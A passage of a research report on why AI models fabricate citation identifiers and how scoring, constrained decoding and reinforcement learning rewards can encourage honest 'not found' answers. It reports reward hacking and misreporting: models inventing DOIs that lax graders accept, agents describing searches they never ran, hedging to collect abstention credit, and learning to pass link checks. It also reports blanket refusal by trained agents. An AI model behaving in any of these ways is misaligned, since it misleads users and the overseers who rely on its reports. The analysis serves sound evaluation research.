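Anthropic sells a feature that splits the user's documents into sentences and has the model cite those sentences (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's *Citations* describes these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. According to Anthropic's *Search results*, citations of search results include the source and title that the developer supplied. So a wrong URL in the developer's data would appear unchanged in the answer.

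No published experiment seems to compare numbered citations with typed URLs on the same questions. The closest evidence is a customer testimonial on Anthropic's website from the head of Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms. He says the feature cut "source hallucinations and formatting issues" from 10% to 0%, but he gives no sample size and doesn't separate the two problems. Rao and colleagues suggest limiting models to URLs they have visited, but leave that for future work.

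Another method, constrained decoding, lets the model write the identifier but restricts its choices at every token. Software arranges the permitted identifiers in a trie, a tree in which each branch adds a token, and sets the probability of every token that doesn't continue a permitted identifier to zero. Suppose an agent has retrieved only the two *Nature* papers whose DOIs begin 10.1038/s41586-025-09962 and 10.1038/s41586-026-10549. Once it has written "10.1038/s41586-02", it can continue only with 5 or 6, and that choice determines the rest of the DOI.

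*Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) presents a faster way to run constrained decoding on AI chips, where simple versions are too slow for practical use. *GRAFT* (2026) applies constrained decoding to a search system for scientific papers. Neither paper evaluates the method on DOIs in written reports, though the principle is the same.

Both designs rule out fabricated identifiers, as long as the stored ones are real, but a model can still choose the wrong source. Constrained decoding could even cause this error where the model would otherwise have fabricated an identifier. Once the model starts to write an identifier, it has to finish with a permitted one, even if the right paper isn't among the options. The software therefore needs to let the model give no source.

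### Does the source support the claim?

A person or another model has to read a source to find out whether it supports a claim. *LongSearchEval* (2026) lets its checking model open only the pages that the answer cites. A checker that could search might find better evidence elsewhere and pass a claim that the cited page doesn't support. *LongSearchEval* also records timeouts and robot checks separately, so a page the checker couldn't open doesn't count as a fabricated link.

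Requiring a supporting quotation, as *MuninAI* does, makes this check easier, but *MuninAI*'s reading tool still misread the source in about 9% of the cases where it gave an answer. The automatic judge that scores *MuninAI*'s final answers compares each claim with one passage at a time, so it rejects true claims that depend on two passages together.

These checks also depend on access to the cited paper. Rao and colleagues cite a test in which a checker was nearly perfect when it could read the paper, but only 66% to 80% accurate when the paper was behind a paywall.

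People make these mistakes too. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a 2017 review of 15 studies in which 14.5% of the citations checked misrepresented their source, usually seriously. A paper retracted for fraud can also pass all four checks, because it exists and its content supports the citation. Catching it requires separately checking a list of retractions, such as the Retraction Watch database, which has more than 60,000 entries.

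## How should a test score an honest "not found"?

Most tests of AI models give zero to a model that invents a DOI and also to one that admits it doesn't have the DOI. Kalai and colleagues blame this scoring for much of the fabrication that remains after post-training. They propose telling the model how a test will score errors and abstentions, and giving abstentions some credit.

### Why guessing pays

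Suppose a model thinks a DOI is 40% likely to be right. Accuracy scoring gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so writing the DOI earns 0.4 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Even a DOI with a 1% chance of being right would be worth writing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer, because at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1.

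They also show the effect in the real scores of two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models first got each question alone, then with an instruction to guess if unsure.

| Model | Instructions | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
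| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

When the prompt contained only the question, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A developer choosing by ordinary accuracy would therefore have picked the model that guesses. When the instructions asked both models to guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy. Judging by the totals, only about 9% of its extra answers were right, so declining those questions the first time was reasonable.

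### Giving credit for an abstention

Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric in which the question states that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. A guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, so the model should answer only if p is greater than t, the correctness threshold. If t = 0.75, a model that is 40% sure of a DOI earns 0.4 on average by giving it and 0.75 by abstaining.

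Many exams subtract points for errors instead, which creates the same incentive. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t leaves a right answer at 1, moves an abstention to 0 and gives a wrong answer a penalty of

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a penalty of 3. With that penalty, giving the doubtful DOI scores 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 on average, and abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prefer the version with a reward because they find it easier to understand.

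An obvious objection is that the penalty is arbitrary. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't say by how much. For identifiers, the costs to the reader give at least a rough guide:

L = (cost of a wrong answer compared with none) / (benefit of a right answer compared with none)

If a working DOI saves a reader one minute of searching and a wrong one wastes three, L is 3 and the threshold t is 0.75. In a court filing, where an invented case can lead to a fine, t should be much closer to 1. No single threshold suits both uses, which is a good reason to state the threshold in the question.

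### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a simple protection against fabrication. The model answers a question twice, independently, then checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the same 4,326 questions.

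The first table shows the results when the question didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers come from subtracting one published score from another, so they could be off by a point.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Right, with the check (%) | Wrong, with the check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
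| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Opus 4.5. But it also lowered accuracy in all four, so each would have dropped on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues then added the rubric to each question. The second table gives the average scores on the penalty scale.

| Model | No penalty | No penalty, with the check | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, with the check |
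|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Under the open rubric, the check helped every model, with or without a penalty. Without a penalty, the model was instructed never to abstain, so it used the check to pick the better of its two answers. That could hardly hurt its accuracy, which makes the improvement less impressive.

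The check also raised scores when errors were penalised but the model wasn't told about the penalty. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, went from 0.43 to 0.52. The benefit of stating the penalty is clearer in the scores without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question didn't mention it and 0.18 when it did, and Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models adjusted to the stated penalty, but not enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

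Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure they want it to be. A model could abstain correctly on a test that states a confidence threshold of 0.75 and still invent a DOI when a user asks for one without stating a threshold. A company could put a threshold in its research agent's standing instructions, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work over a long task.

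### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The ten came from two well-known collections, plus SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam.

WildBench, which uses real user chats, is the exception, but even it could score an invented reference in an otherwise useful answer higher than an admission that the model has none. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations.

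Humanity's Last Exam also measures whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. But a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would score perfectly on this measure, and its user would still receive the invented answers.

Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the main benchmarks, because they expect developers to largely ignore separate tests of hallucination. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, made a partial change of this kind when it revised its widely used overall index in October 2026. Accuracy on a test called AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding wrong answers on the same test counts for 5%. If a model answers half the questions correctly and a quarter wrongly, and leaves the rest unanswered, these weights mean that a guess raises its score only if it is at least about 67% likely to be right.

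The other 85% of the index seems to give models little reason to abstain. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the new version of Humanity's Last Exam counts for 10% and still uses plain accuracy. But a separate Artificial Analysis index includes the exam's multiple-choice questions with an option to decline, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend.

### AA-Omniscience

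Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience*, had an automated agent generate 6,000 difficult questions from authoritative sources. They cover 42 subjects in areas such as law, health and software. Models answer without tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score is

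100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

This scoring takes off 1 point for a wrong answer, so a model gains on average by answering only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate models, at 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best main score, at only 4.8.

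Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models tested. The most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions.

Scores have since risen, so a model that refused every question would no longer rank well. The table gives October 2026 results on a revised set of 3,000 questions. It draws on Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The shares of wrong answers, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and the last column are approximations calculated from the published figures.

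| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 46 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.5 | 54 | 45 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 46 | 42 |

The size of the penalty largely determines the ranking. Fable 5.1 leads on accuracy but comes last with a penalty of 3, while a penalty of 9 would put Argon first. The last column is a little unfair to the Claude models, which might have abstained more if the instructions had mentioned a penalty of 3. Stating the penalty in the instructions would show whether they can. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked three newer models above Carbon on the overall index, so the models in this table are no longer the strongest.

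The score also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026) reports that Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the old questions and 4% on the revised set, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. The revision corrected ambiguous and faulty questions, which may have caused many of a cautious model's apparent errors.

A good score on AA-Omniscience also isn't direct evidence that a model won't invent identifiers such as DOIs, because Jackson and colleagues deliberately avoided questions about publishing details and page numbers, except in fields such as law where specific provisions matter.

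### When the agent can search

None of this covers an agent that could have looked the source up. An open rubric treats the model's chance of being right as fixed, but an agent can raise that chance by searching. A "not found" report is also a claim that may be wrong, and somebody can check it.

A flat reward for abstaining doesn't reflect either point. With t = 0.75, an agent asked for a nonexistent paper earns 0.75 whether it searched five catalogues or none. If the paper exists and a search would find it 80% of the time, searching raises the agent's average score from 0.75 to 0.95. With t = 0.9, the gain is only 0.08. Searching also takes time and money, so a generous reward for abstaining can leave too little gain to justify the search.

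The scores below are this report's own extension of the scheme by Kalai and colleagues. The numbers are illustrative, and no published benchmark appears to use them. Each score depends on whether the source was retrievable and whether the agent's log shows a proper search.

| Answer | Source retrievable | Source not retrievable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identifier | 1 | 1, if the source exists |
| Fabricated or mismatched identifier | 0 | 0 |
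| Not-found report after a proper search | 0.75 | 1 |
| Not-found report that admits there was no proper search | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Not-found report that describes a search the agent didn't make | 0 | 0 |

Giving half credit to an agent that admits it didn't search discourages guessing, though it may seem too generous. If that answer scored 0, an agent that had skipped the search would score higher on average by writing a DOI with a 40% chance of being right. With these numbers, admitting that it hasn't searched scores higher than guessing, and searching scores highest.

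Suppose a test has 100 requests, 80 for retrievable papers and 20 for papers that don't exist. One agent never searches and says each time that it didn't search. Another always writes an identifier from memory and gets 40% of the real papers right. A third searches every time. For the 80 real papers, it gives 50 correct identifiers, 18 wrong ones and 12 false not-found reports. For the other 20, it gives 18 correct not-found reports and 2 fabricated identifiers.

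| Agent | Accuracy | Flat reward of 0.75 | Score that depends on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches, always abstains | 0 | 75 | 50 |
| Never searches, always guesses | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Always searches | 50 | 72.5 | 77 |

With the flat reward, the first agent, which does nothing, outscores the third, which searches. This makes some sense because only 71% of the third agent's identifiers are right, below the 75% threshold. But the reader learns nothing from the first agent, while the third finds 50 papers and correctly reports that 18 others couldn't be found.

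Such a test would be harder to build than a set of factual questions. Its designers would have to know which sources are retrievable. They could remove papers from a closed collection, as the experiments with *MuninAI* did. On the open web, they would have to run their own searches at about the same time as the agent and with the same tools, because pages disappear and sites block robots. They would also have to define a proper search, for example as looking up the exact title in two catalogues and trying at least one differently worded query. Otherwise an agent could earn credit for "not found" after one vague query. If the search tool returns only errors, an agent that reports this should get full credit, since it has no better answer to give.

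The closest existing benchmark may be Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis runs to test agents on 120 legal tasks. It checks the finished work against the source documents, and a single material hallucination cancels all credit, even if the work meets every other requirement. This strongly discourages an agent from adding doubtful details to good work. But the published description doesn't mention any credit for reporting that something is missing. If there is none, an agent that can't meet the requirements honestly would score no worse by inventing something.

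### What a good not-found report contains

A bare "I couldn't find it" is honest but leaves the reader to start the search again. A useful report lists where the agent looked, what it searched for and the nearest match, and marks any identifier from memory as unverified. For Crossref's example article, it might read: "I searched Crossref and PubMed for the exact title and for the first author, and neither returned the article. The closest result is a later paper by the same author in the same journal. From memory, the DOI begins 10.1006/jmbi.1998, but I couldn't confirm the remaining digits."

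From this answer, the reader can see which catalogues are left to try and whether the agent misspelled the title. The nearest match may be the right paper, because users often misremember a title or a year, but it has to be labelled as a near match or it becomes a mismatched citation. The partial DOI gives only the part that a model can work out and leaves out the digits it would have to invent.

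If the test treats a remembered identifier as an ordinary answer, agents will leave out useful leads. If there is no penalty for a wrong one, agents can add an invented DOI to every report. A small adjustment, such as adding 0.1 points for a correct identifier and subtracting 0.05 for a wrong one, would make a lead worth including if it is more than one-third likely to be right. The 40% DOI would just qualify, and one with a 1% chance wouldn't.

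This only works if the agent has some idea of how likely it is to be right. Removing the reward for ignoring doubt doesn't teach an agent when to doubt an answer. For example, when Chandradevan and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to answer "unknown" if it had no evidence, the answers it withheld were mostly correct. A test should therefore report incorrect "not found" answers separately from fabricated identifiers, so that a model can't appear to improve just by declining more often.

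### Graders that never open the links

All of these schemes assume that the grader can recognise a wrong identifier. In many tests the grader is another AI model, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers even in mathematics. If the grader accepts a share g of the wrong identifiers, a guess with probability p of being right earns

p + (1 − p) × g

For the 40% DOI, this exceeds 0.75 once g is above about 58%. A grader that judges only whether citations look right could easily pass that share of wrong ones, and the model would then score better by guessing, despite the reward for abstaining.

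Checking that the link opens doesn't solve this for PMIDs, because most of the numbers are in use. In the range from early 2026, about 88% belonged to an article. If a grader accepted any PMID that opened, a guess in that range with a 40% chance of being right would score about 0.93 on average.

The easiest approach is to ask for the identifier of one known paper, so that the grader can compare the answer with the correct string. AA-Omniscience similarly uses a model to compare each response with a reference answer. A request for five sources on a topic has no answer key, so the grader has to look up each identifier and compare the record with the citation. Not-found reports need checking too, because a model can write "I searched PubMed and Crossref" without searching either. The grader can detect this only from the agent's log.

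## Can training make a model report that it found nothing?

Training can do this, within limits. With suitable rewards, models learn to decline many of the questions they would otherwise get wrong, and in the best experiments they lose few correct answers. But most of the evidence comes from small models answering trivia or maths questions, and none of the experiments trained a model on requests for identifiers.

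### How a reward can teach invention

Much of this work uses a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, a grader gives each answer a reward, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. How strongly it does so depends on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

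Suppose a model answers a request for a DOI eight times. It gives the right DOI once and a wrong one five times, and it says "I don't know" twice. The table shows the advantages with two kinds of reward, and then with a grader that can't look up DOIs and accepts any that look right.

| Answer | Only right answers earn a reward | +1 right, 0 abstain, −1 wrong | Either reward, grader accepts any DOI |
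|---|---|---|---|
| Right DOI | +2.65 | +2.12 | +0.58 |
| Wrong DOI | −0.38 | −0.71 | +0.58 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | +0.71 | −1.73 |

If only right answers earn a reward, an abstention scores the same as an invented DOI. When none of the eight answers in a group is right, their rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that question. Training can therefore make abstaining less likely, but never more likely.

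The results are worse in the last column, where training makes wrong DOIs more likely and strongly discourages abstentions. Penalising errors doesn't help, because the grader never detects them. This failure is the conjectured cause of o1-preview's fake recipe links.

### Does abstention really decline?

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition maths problems, rewarding only right answers, and then gave them questions that have no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. None of the four trained models declined more than 16% of the questions in any of the three test sets.

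*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) found a similar pattern with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from. That comparison is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, since both models had learned to reason mainly by imitating other models' written reasoning. Tülu 3, an open model, allows a better test because its developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The first two stages mostly raised abstention, and the last one, reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers, lowered it.

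The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that such models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't. Training on final answers may therefore leave the doubt in place but weaken its effect on what the model tells the user.

The closest evidence for research agents comes from Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026). *BAPO* compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version that other researchers had trained to search, again with rewards only for correctness. The test set appears to have 80 questions, and on that basis the published percentages work out as follows.

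| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 32 | 15 |
| After training | 41 | 36 | 3 |

After training, the agent answered eight more questions correctly. But it reported not knowing the answer on only 3 of the 39 questions it didn't get right, down from 15 of 47 before training. When it did give an answer, it was right 53% of the time, up from 51%, so readers have little more reason to believe a confident answer than before.

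Reasoning doesn't always have this effect, since Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning switched on, particularly on obscure facts.

### Penalising wrong answers

The simplest remedy is the three-valued reward in the table above. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with this reward and compared them with models trained on a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

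| Model and reward | With documents: right (%) | With documents: wrong (%) | Without: right (%) | Without: wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 32.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two values | 52.2 | 47.7 | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three values | 44.4 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 38.6 | 46.5 | 22.7 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two values | 47.9 | 50.1 | 28.6 | 70.6 |
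| Qwen2.5-7B, three values | 37.6 | 14.6 | 18.6 | 12.9 |

With the two-valued reward, the models almost stopped abstaining. Adding the third value restored abstention, but it reduced right answers as well as wrong ones. Llama with documents gave about 8 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 29 fewer wrong ones. Qwen without documents gave a third fewer right answers and over four-fifths fewer wrong ones.

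The trained Llama was reasonably good at abstaining when it should. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, it declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong. Models trained only for accuracy got nearly all of the same questions wrong.

This reward encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones in a group, so in effect it teaches the model to answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, which raises that threshold to 75%. Wrong answers on one test set fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but right answers also fell, from 56.6% to 50.5%.

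Wei and colleagues call this excessive abstention and recommend the neutral reward of 0. But their overall score also counts an abstention as 0, so it is almost bound to favour the neutral reward. The more cautious model would be the better choice for a court filing, and it scores higher overall, 51.6 to 49.2, if an abstention is worth half a point.

### Adding questions that have no answer

Another remedy is to change the training data while keeping the reward for ordinary questions the same. Song and colleagues had o3-mini rewrite competition problems to make them unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary number. The reward was 1 for a right answer to a solvable problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an unsolvable one, and 0 otherwise.

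They replaced 10% of the training problems with these. The next table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined after training without the new problems and after training with them. The last column shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of solvable school maths problems.

| Model | Unanswerable maths (%) | Unanswerable factual questions (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
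| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 |

The effect is impressive for such a small change, except in the smallest model. The loss of accuracy varied between tests. The three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on 40 problems from a 2023 competition, but only 1 or 2 points on a much larger set of olympiad problems. When unanswerable problems made up half the data, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems dropped from about 55% to 45%.

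The jump on factual questions may be partly due to caution spreading from maths to facts. But Song and colleagues used only factual questions that have no answer, such as "where are all aliens located?", so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored 100%.

Their data also contains errors. When two of them checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems, only about 87% were unanswerable. If the same is true of the training set, about one in eight of the problems the model was rewarded for declining were answerable. A training set of requests for missing papers would have the same flaw if its designers failed to notice that some of the papers were available.

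### Paying a search agent to give up

Search agents are harder to train this way because they can give up in one sentence instead of searching for many steps. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with up to 20 rounds per question. The model earned a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a fixed amount in between for "not enough information".

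Even a reward of 0.05 for declining ruined the agent. It declined 99.9% of the questions and got none right.

This seems odd at first, because the three-valued reward of Wei and colleagues gives far more for abstaining. GRPO uses only rewards relative to the group, so +1, 0 and −1 have the same effect as 1, 0.5 and 0. The task probably explains the difference. The models in the earlier experiment were given documents or answered from memory, and could get many questions right from the start. An agent that hasn't learned to search will often produce a group with no right answer at all. In such a group, dividing by the standard deviation gives an abstention the same advantage whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.5, so the agent learns to give up before it learns to search.

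When the agent first practised on 5,000 successful searches by a larger model, the collapse didn't happen. Zhang and colleagues then compared fixed rewards with one that depends on the question:

reward for declining = 1 − p^γ − correction

Here p is how often an earlier version of the agent, trained without abstention, got that question right. The exponent γ (gamma) is called the courage factor, and lowering it makes declining less attractive. The correction lowers the reward when the agent declines more of the current batch than expected from those success rates, and raises it when the agent declines less.

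| Reward for declining | Right (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8 | 42.1 | 14.1 |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| Adjusted, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 15.9 |

With γ at 0.2, the setting that Zhang and colleagues prefer, the agent avoided more than a third of its wrong answers and lost only 2.3 points of accuracy. With a fixed reward of 0.2, it avoided about as many errors but lost 6.4 points, so the adjustment was a real improvement. However, ignoring the correction, this setting makes answering worthwhile once an answer is about 25% likely to be right, which is a very low threshold for giving a DOI. At γ = 1 the threshold is 50%, but the adjusted reward has little advantage over a fixed one. It gives two more right answers per 100 than the fixed reward of 0.6, and about two more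 wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues instead give their agent a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" only if none of its eight attempts at the question was right. In a preliminary test with this rule alone, the model still learned to avoid hard questions. They therefore mostly withhold the reward until accuracy has stopped improving, and after that they withhold it for questions where the agent's answers still vary a lot.

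Liu and colleagues report that this raised reliability by 15.8 points on average, but the number is hard to interpret. They define reliability as

(1 − d) × precision + d × accuracy

where d is the share of questions declined and precision is the share of attempted questions that were right. The first term is just accuracy written another way, so the whole formula reduces to accuracy × (1 + d). An agent can raise this score by declining more, as long as its accuracy doesn't fall too far.

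Neither group's main tests contain unanswerable questions, but Zhang and colleagues added some to the training data, as Song and colleagues had done in maths. Without the practice searches, making 30% of the training questions unanswerable led the agent to decline 52.2% of ordinary questions, and its accuracy fell to 30.5%. With the practice searches, it declined only 1.8% and got 55.7% right.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the second result as stubborn overconfidence. A more charitable explanation is that the agent learned to decline questions that have no answer and attempt those that do. It still got over 40% of the answerable questions wrong, so it hadn't learned to recognise its own failures. But a test with only answerable questions can't show whether the agent would correctly report a missing source.

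### Rewarding honest confidence

A model could also give its best guess along with the probability that it is right. One simple reward for this is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated probability. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast was. If a DOI is 40% likely to be right, stating 40% earns 0.16 on average, while claiming certainty earns −0.2. The model does best by being honest.

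But this reward never makes abstaining the better choice. When the model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is the square of its probability of being right, which is never below 0. Abstaining scores 0, so a DOI with a 1% chance of being right still scores slightly more on average, and the model would keep inventing DOIs and labelling them "1%". That is more honest than what most models do now, but the label can get lost when somebody copies the reference, so the software around the model would have to hide answers below some confidence threshold.

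*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compared that kind of filtering with training the model to abstain on its own. Qwen3-14B answered short factual questions without search. The prompt stated a correctness threshold τ (tau). A right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0.

The researchers trained the model with four variants of reinforcement learning, three times each. As an alternative, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs to estimate how likely an answer was to be right. They calibrated this estimate on other questions, and the system showed an answer only if the calibrated estimate exceeded the threshold. Another filter, which needed less compute, used the original model's P(True) score in the same way.

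The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. TriviaQA supplied the training questions, and NQ-Open is a different collection.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered (%) | TriviaQA: wrong among answers (%) | NQ-Open: answered (%) | NQ-Open: wrong among answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 74.1 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 48.5 |
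| Filter using the model's own score | 20.2 | 23.0 | 10.7 | 63.6 |
| Trained selector | 30.9 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 43.0 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious, but on TriviaQA its average score was lower than the low-compute filter's. The selector did better than both, and its three runs took under 2 hours of computer time, compared with almost 24 for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

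This doesn't settle which approach is better in general, because the reinforcement learning runs used only 504 questions and had no practice stage beforehand. Terven and colleagues also point out that a model that never abstains can't learn to do so from the penalty. If the model answers in every attempt at a question, changing the penalty lowers all its rewards by the same amount, and the comparison within the group of attempts removes the change.

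The NQ-Open results are more worrying, because every method in the table scored worse than abstaining on every question. The selector had learned which answers to trust on one set of trivia questions, and that didn't carry over well enough to another set. I would not expect a selector trained on trivia to do better on DOIs.

Identifiers are easier to grade than trivia answers. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed answer after minor clean-up. In a sample they reviewed, 40 of the 62 answers marked wrong were right but worded differently. The sample wasn't representative, but grading errors like these teach a model to withhold good answers. A DOI has hardly any alternative wordings, so exact matching works much better.

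### Rewards that check the citations

A reward can also depend on the sources an agent cites. In the system by Zhang and colleagues, each retrieved document has a label such as "2-1" for the first result of the second search, and the agent cites these labels. A judge model then gives two scores. Coverage, from 0 to 1, measures whether the cited documents contain all the facts needed for the answer. Redundancy, also from 0 to 1, measures how many irrelevant documents the agent cited. Training combines them with the reward for the answer:

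advantage = 2 × answer + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy

Each term is first rescaled within the group. Without the redundancy penalty, an agent could get full coverage by citing everything it retrieved.

Coverage has the largest weight, which gives the agent a strong incentive to find and cite the right documents. But the main comparisons vary only the reward for declining, so they don't show how much the citation scores contribute. The judge needs a list of the correct supporting facts for each question, which exists for these benchmarks but not for an open request such as "find me five sources".

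For identifiers, a simpler reward could subtract points for any DOI that doesn't appear in the agent's log of search results. This needs no judge model and would directly discourage the agent from reconstructing DOIs. A not-found report would have to be exempt from any coverage score, because an agent that found nothing has no supporting document to cite and would otherwise lose points for saying so.

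### What a model may learn instead

Each of these rewards can teach a model something other than honesty. The most obvious example is blanket refusal, as with the agent that declined 99.9% of its questions. Wei and colleagues also saw it when they tested R-Tuning, which trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in all of 256 attempts. On GSM8K, the resulting model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with their three-valued reward declined only 2.7%.

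*AgentAbstain* (2026) avoids rewarding blanket refusal by pairing tasks where an agent should act with tasks where it should abstain, and scoring both. To test sources this way, the same request could be run twice, once with the paper in the search index and once with it removed. An agent that always declined would fail half the test.

Hedging is harder to catch. Kirichenko and colleagues count an answer as an abstention if it communicates uncertainty or caveats. This is reasonable for measuring how models handle vague questions, but it would be a mistake to use it as a training reward for identifiers, because a model could invent a DOI, add "please verify this reference", and be rewarded for abstaining. Models can also express doubt out of habit. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the written reasoning as abstentions, they got more false positives, especially from s1, whose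 developers had encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise itself.

An agent may also give up too early. The correction used by Zhang and colleagues limits this by keeping the overall rate of declining to answer near an expected level, but it doesn't check whether the agent searched properly before it declined. If the search tool broke down for a while, truthful reports of failure could push the rate above that level, and the agent would receive less reward for making them.

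The grader's four checks on finished answers all have gaps, and training rewards an agent for exploiting them. An agent that loses points for dead links, for example, may learn to cite any page that opens. Developers could keep one check out of training and use it only for testing. If dead links disappear while mismatched identifiers become more common, the agent has learned to pass the dead-link check rather than to cite accurately.

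### Would this work for identifiers?

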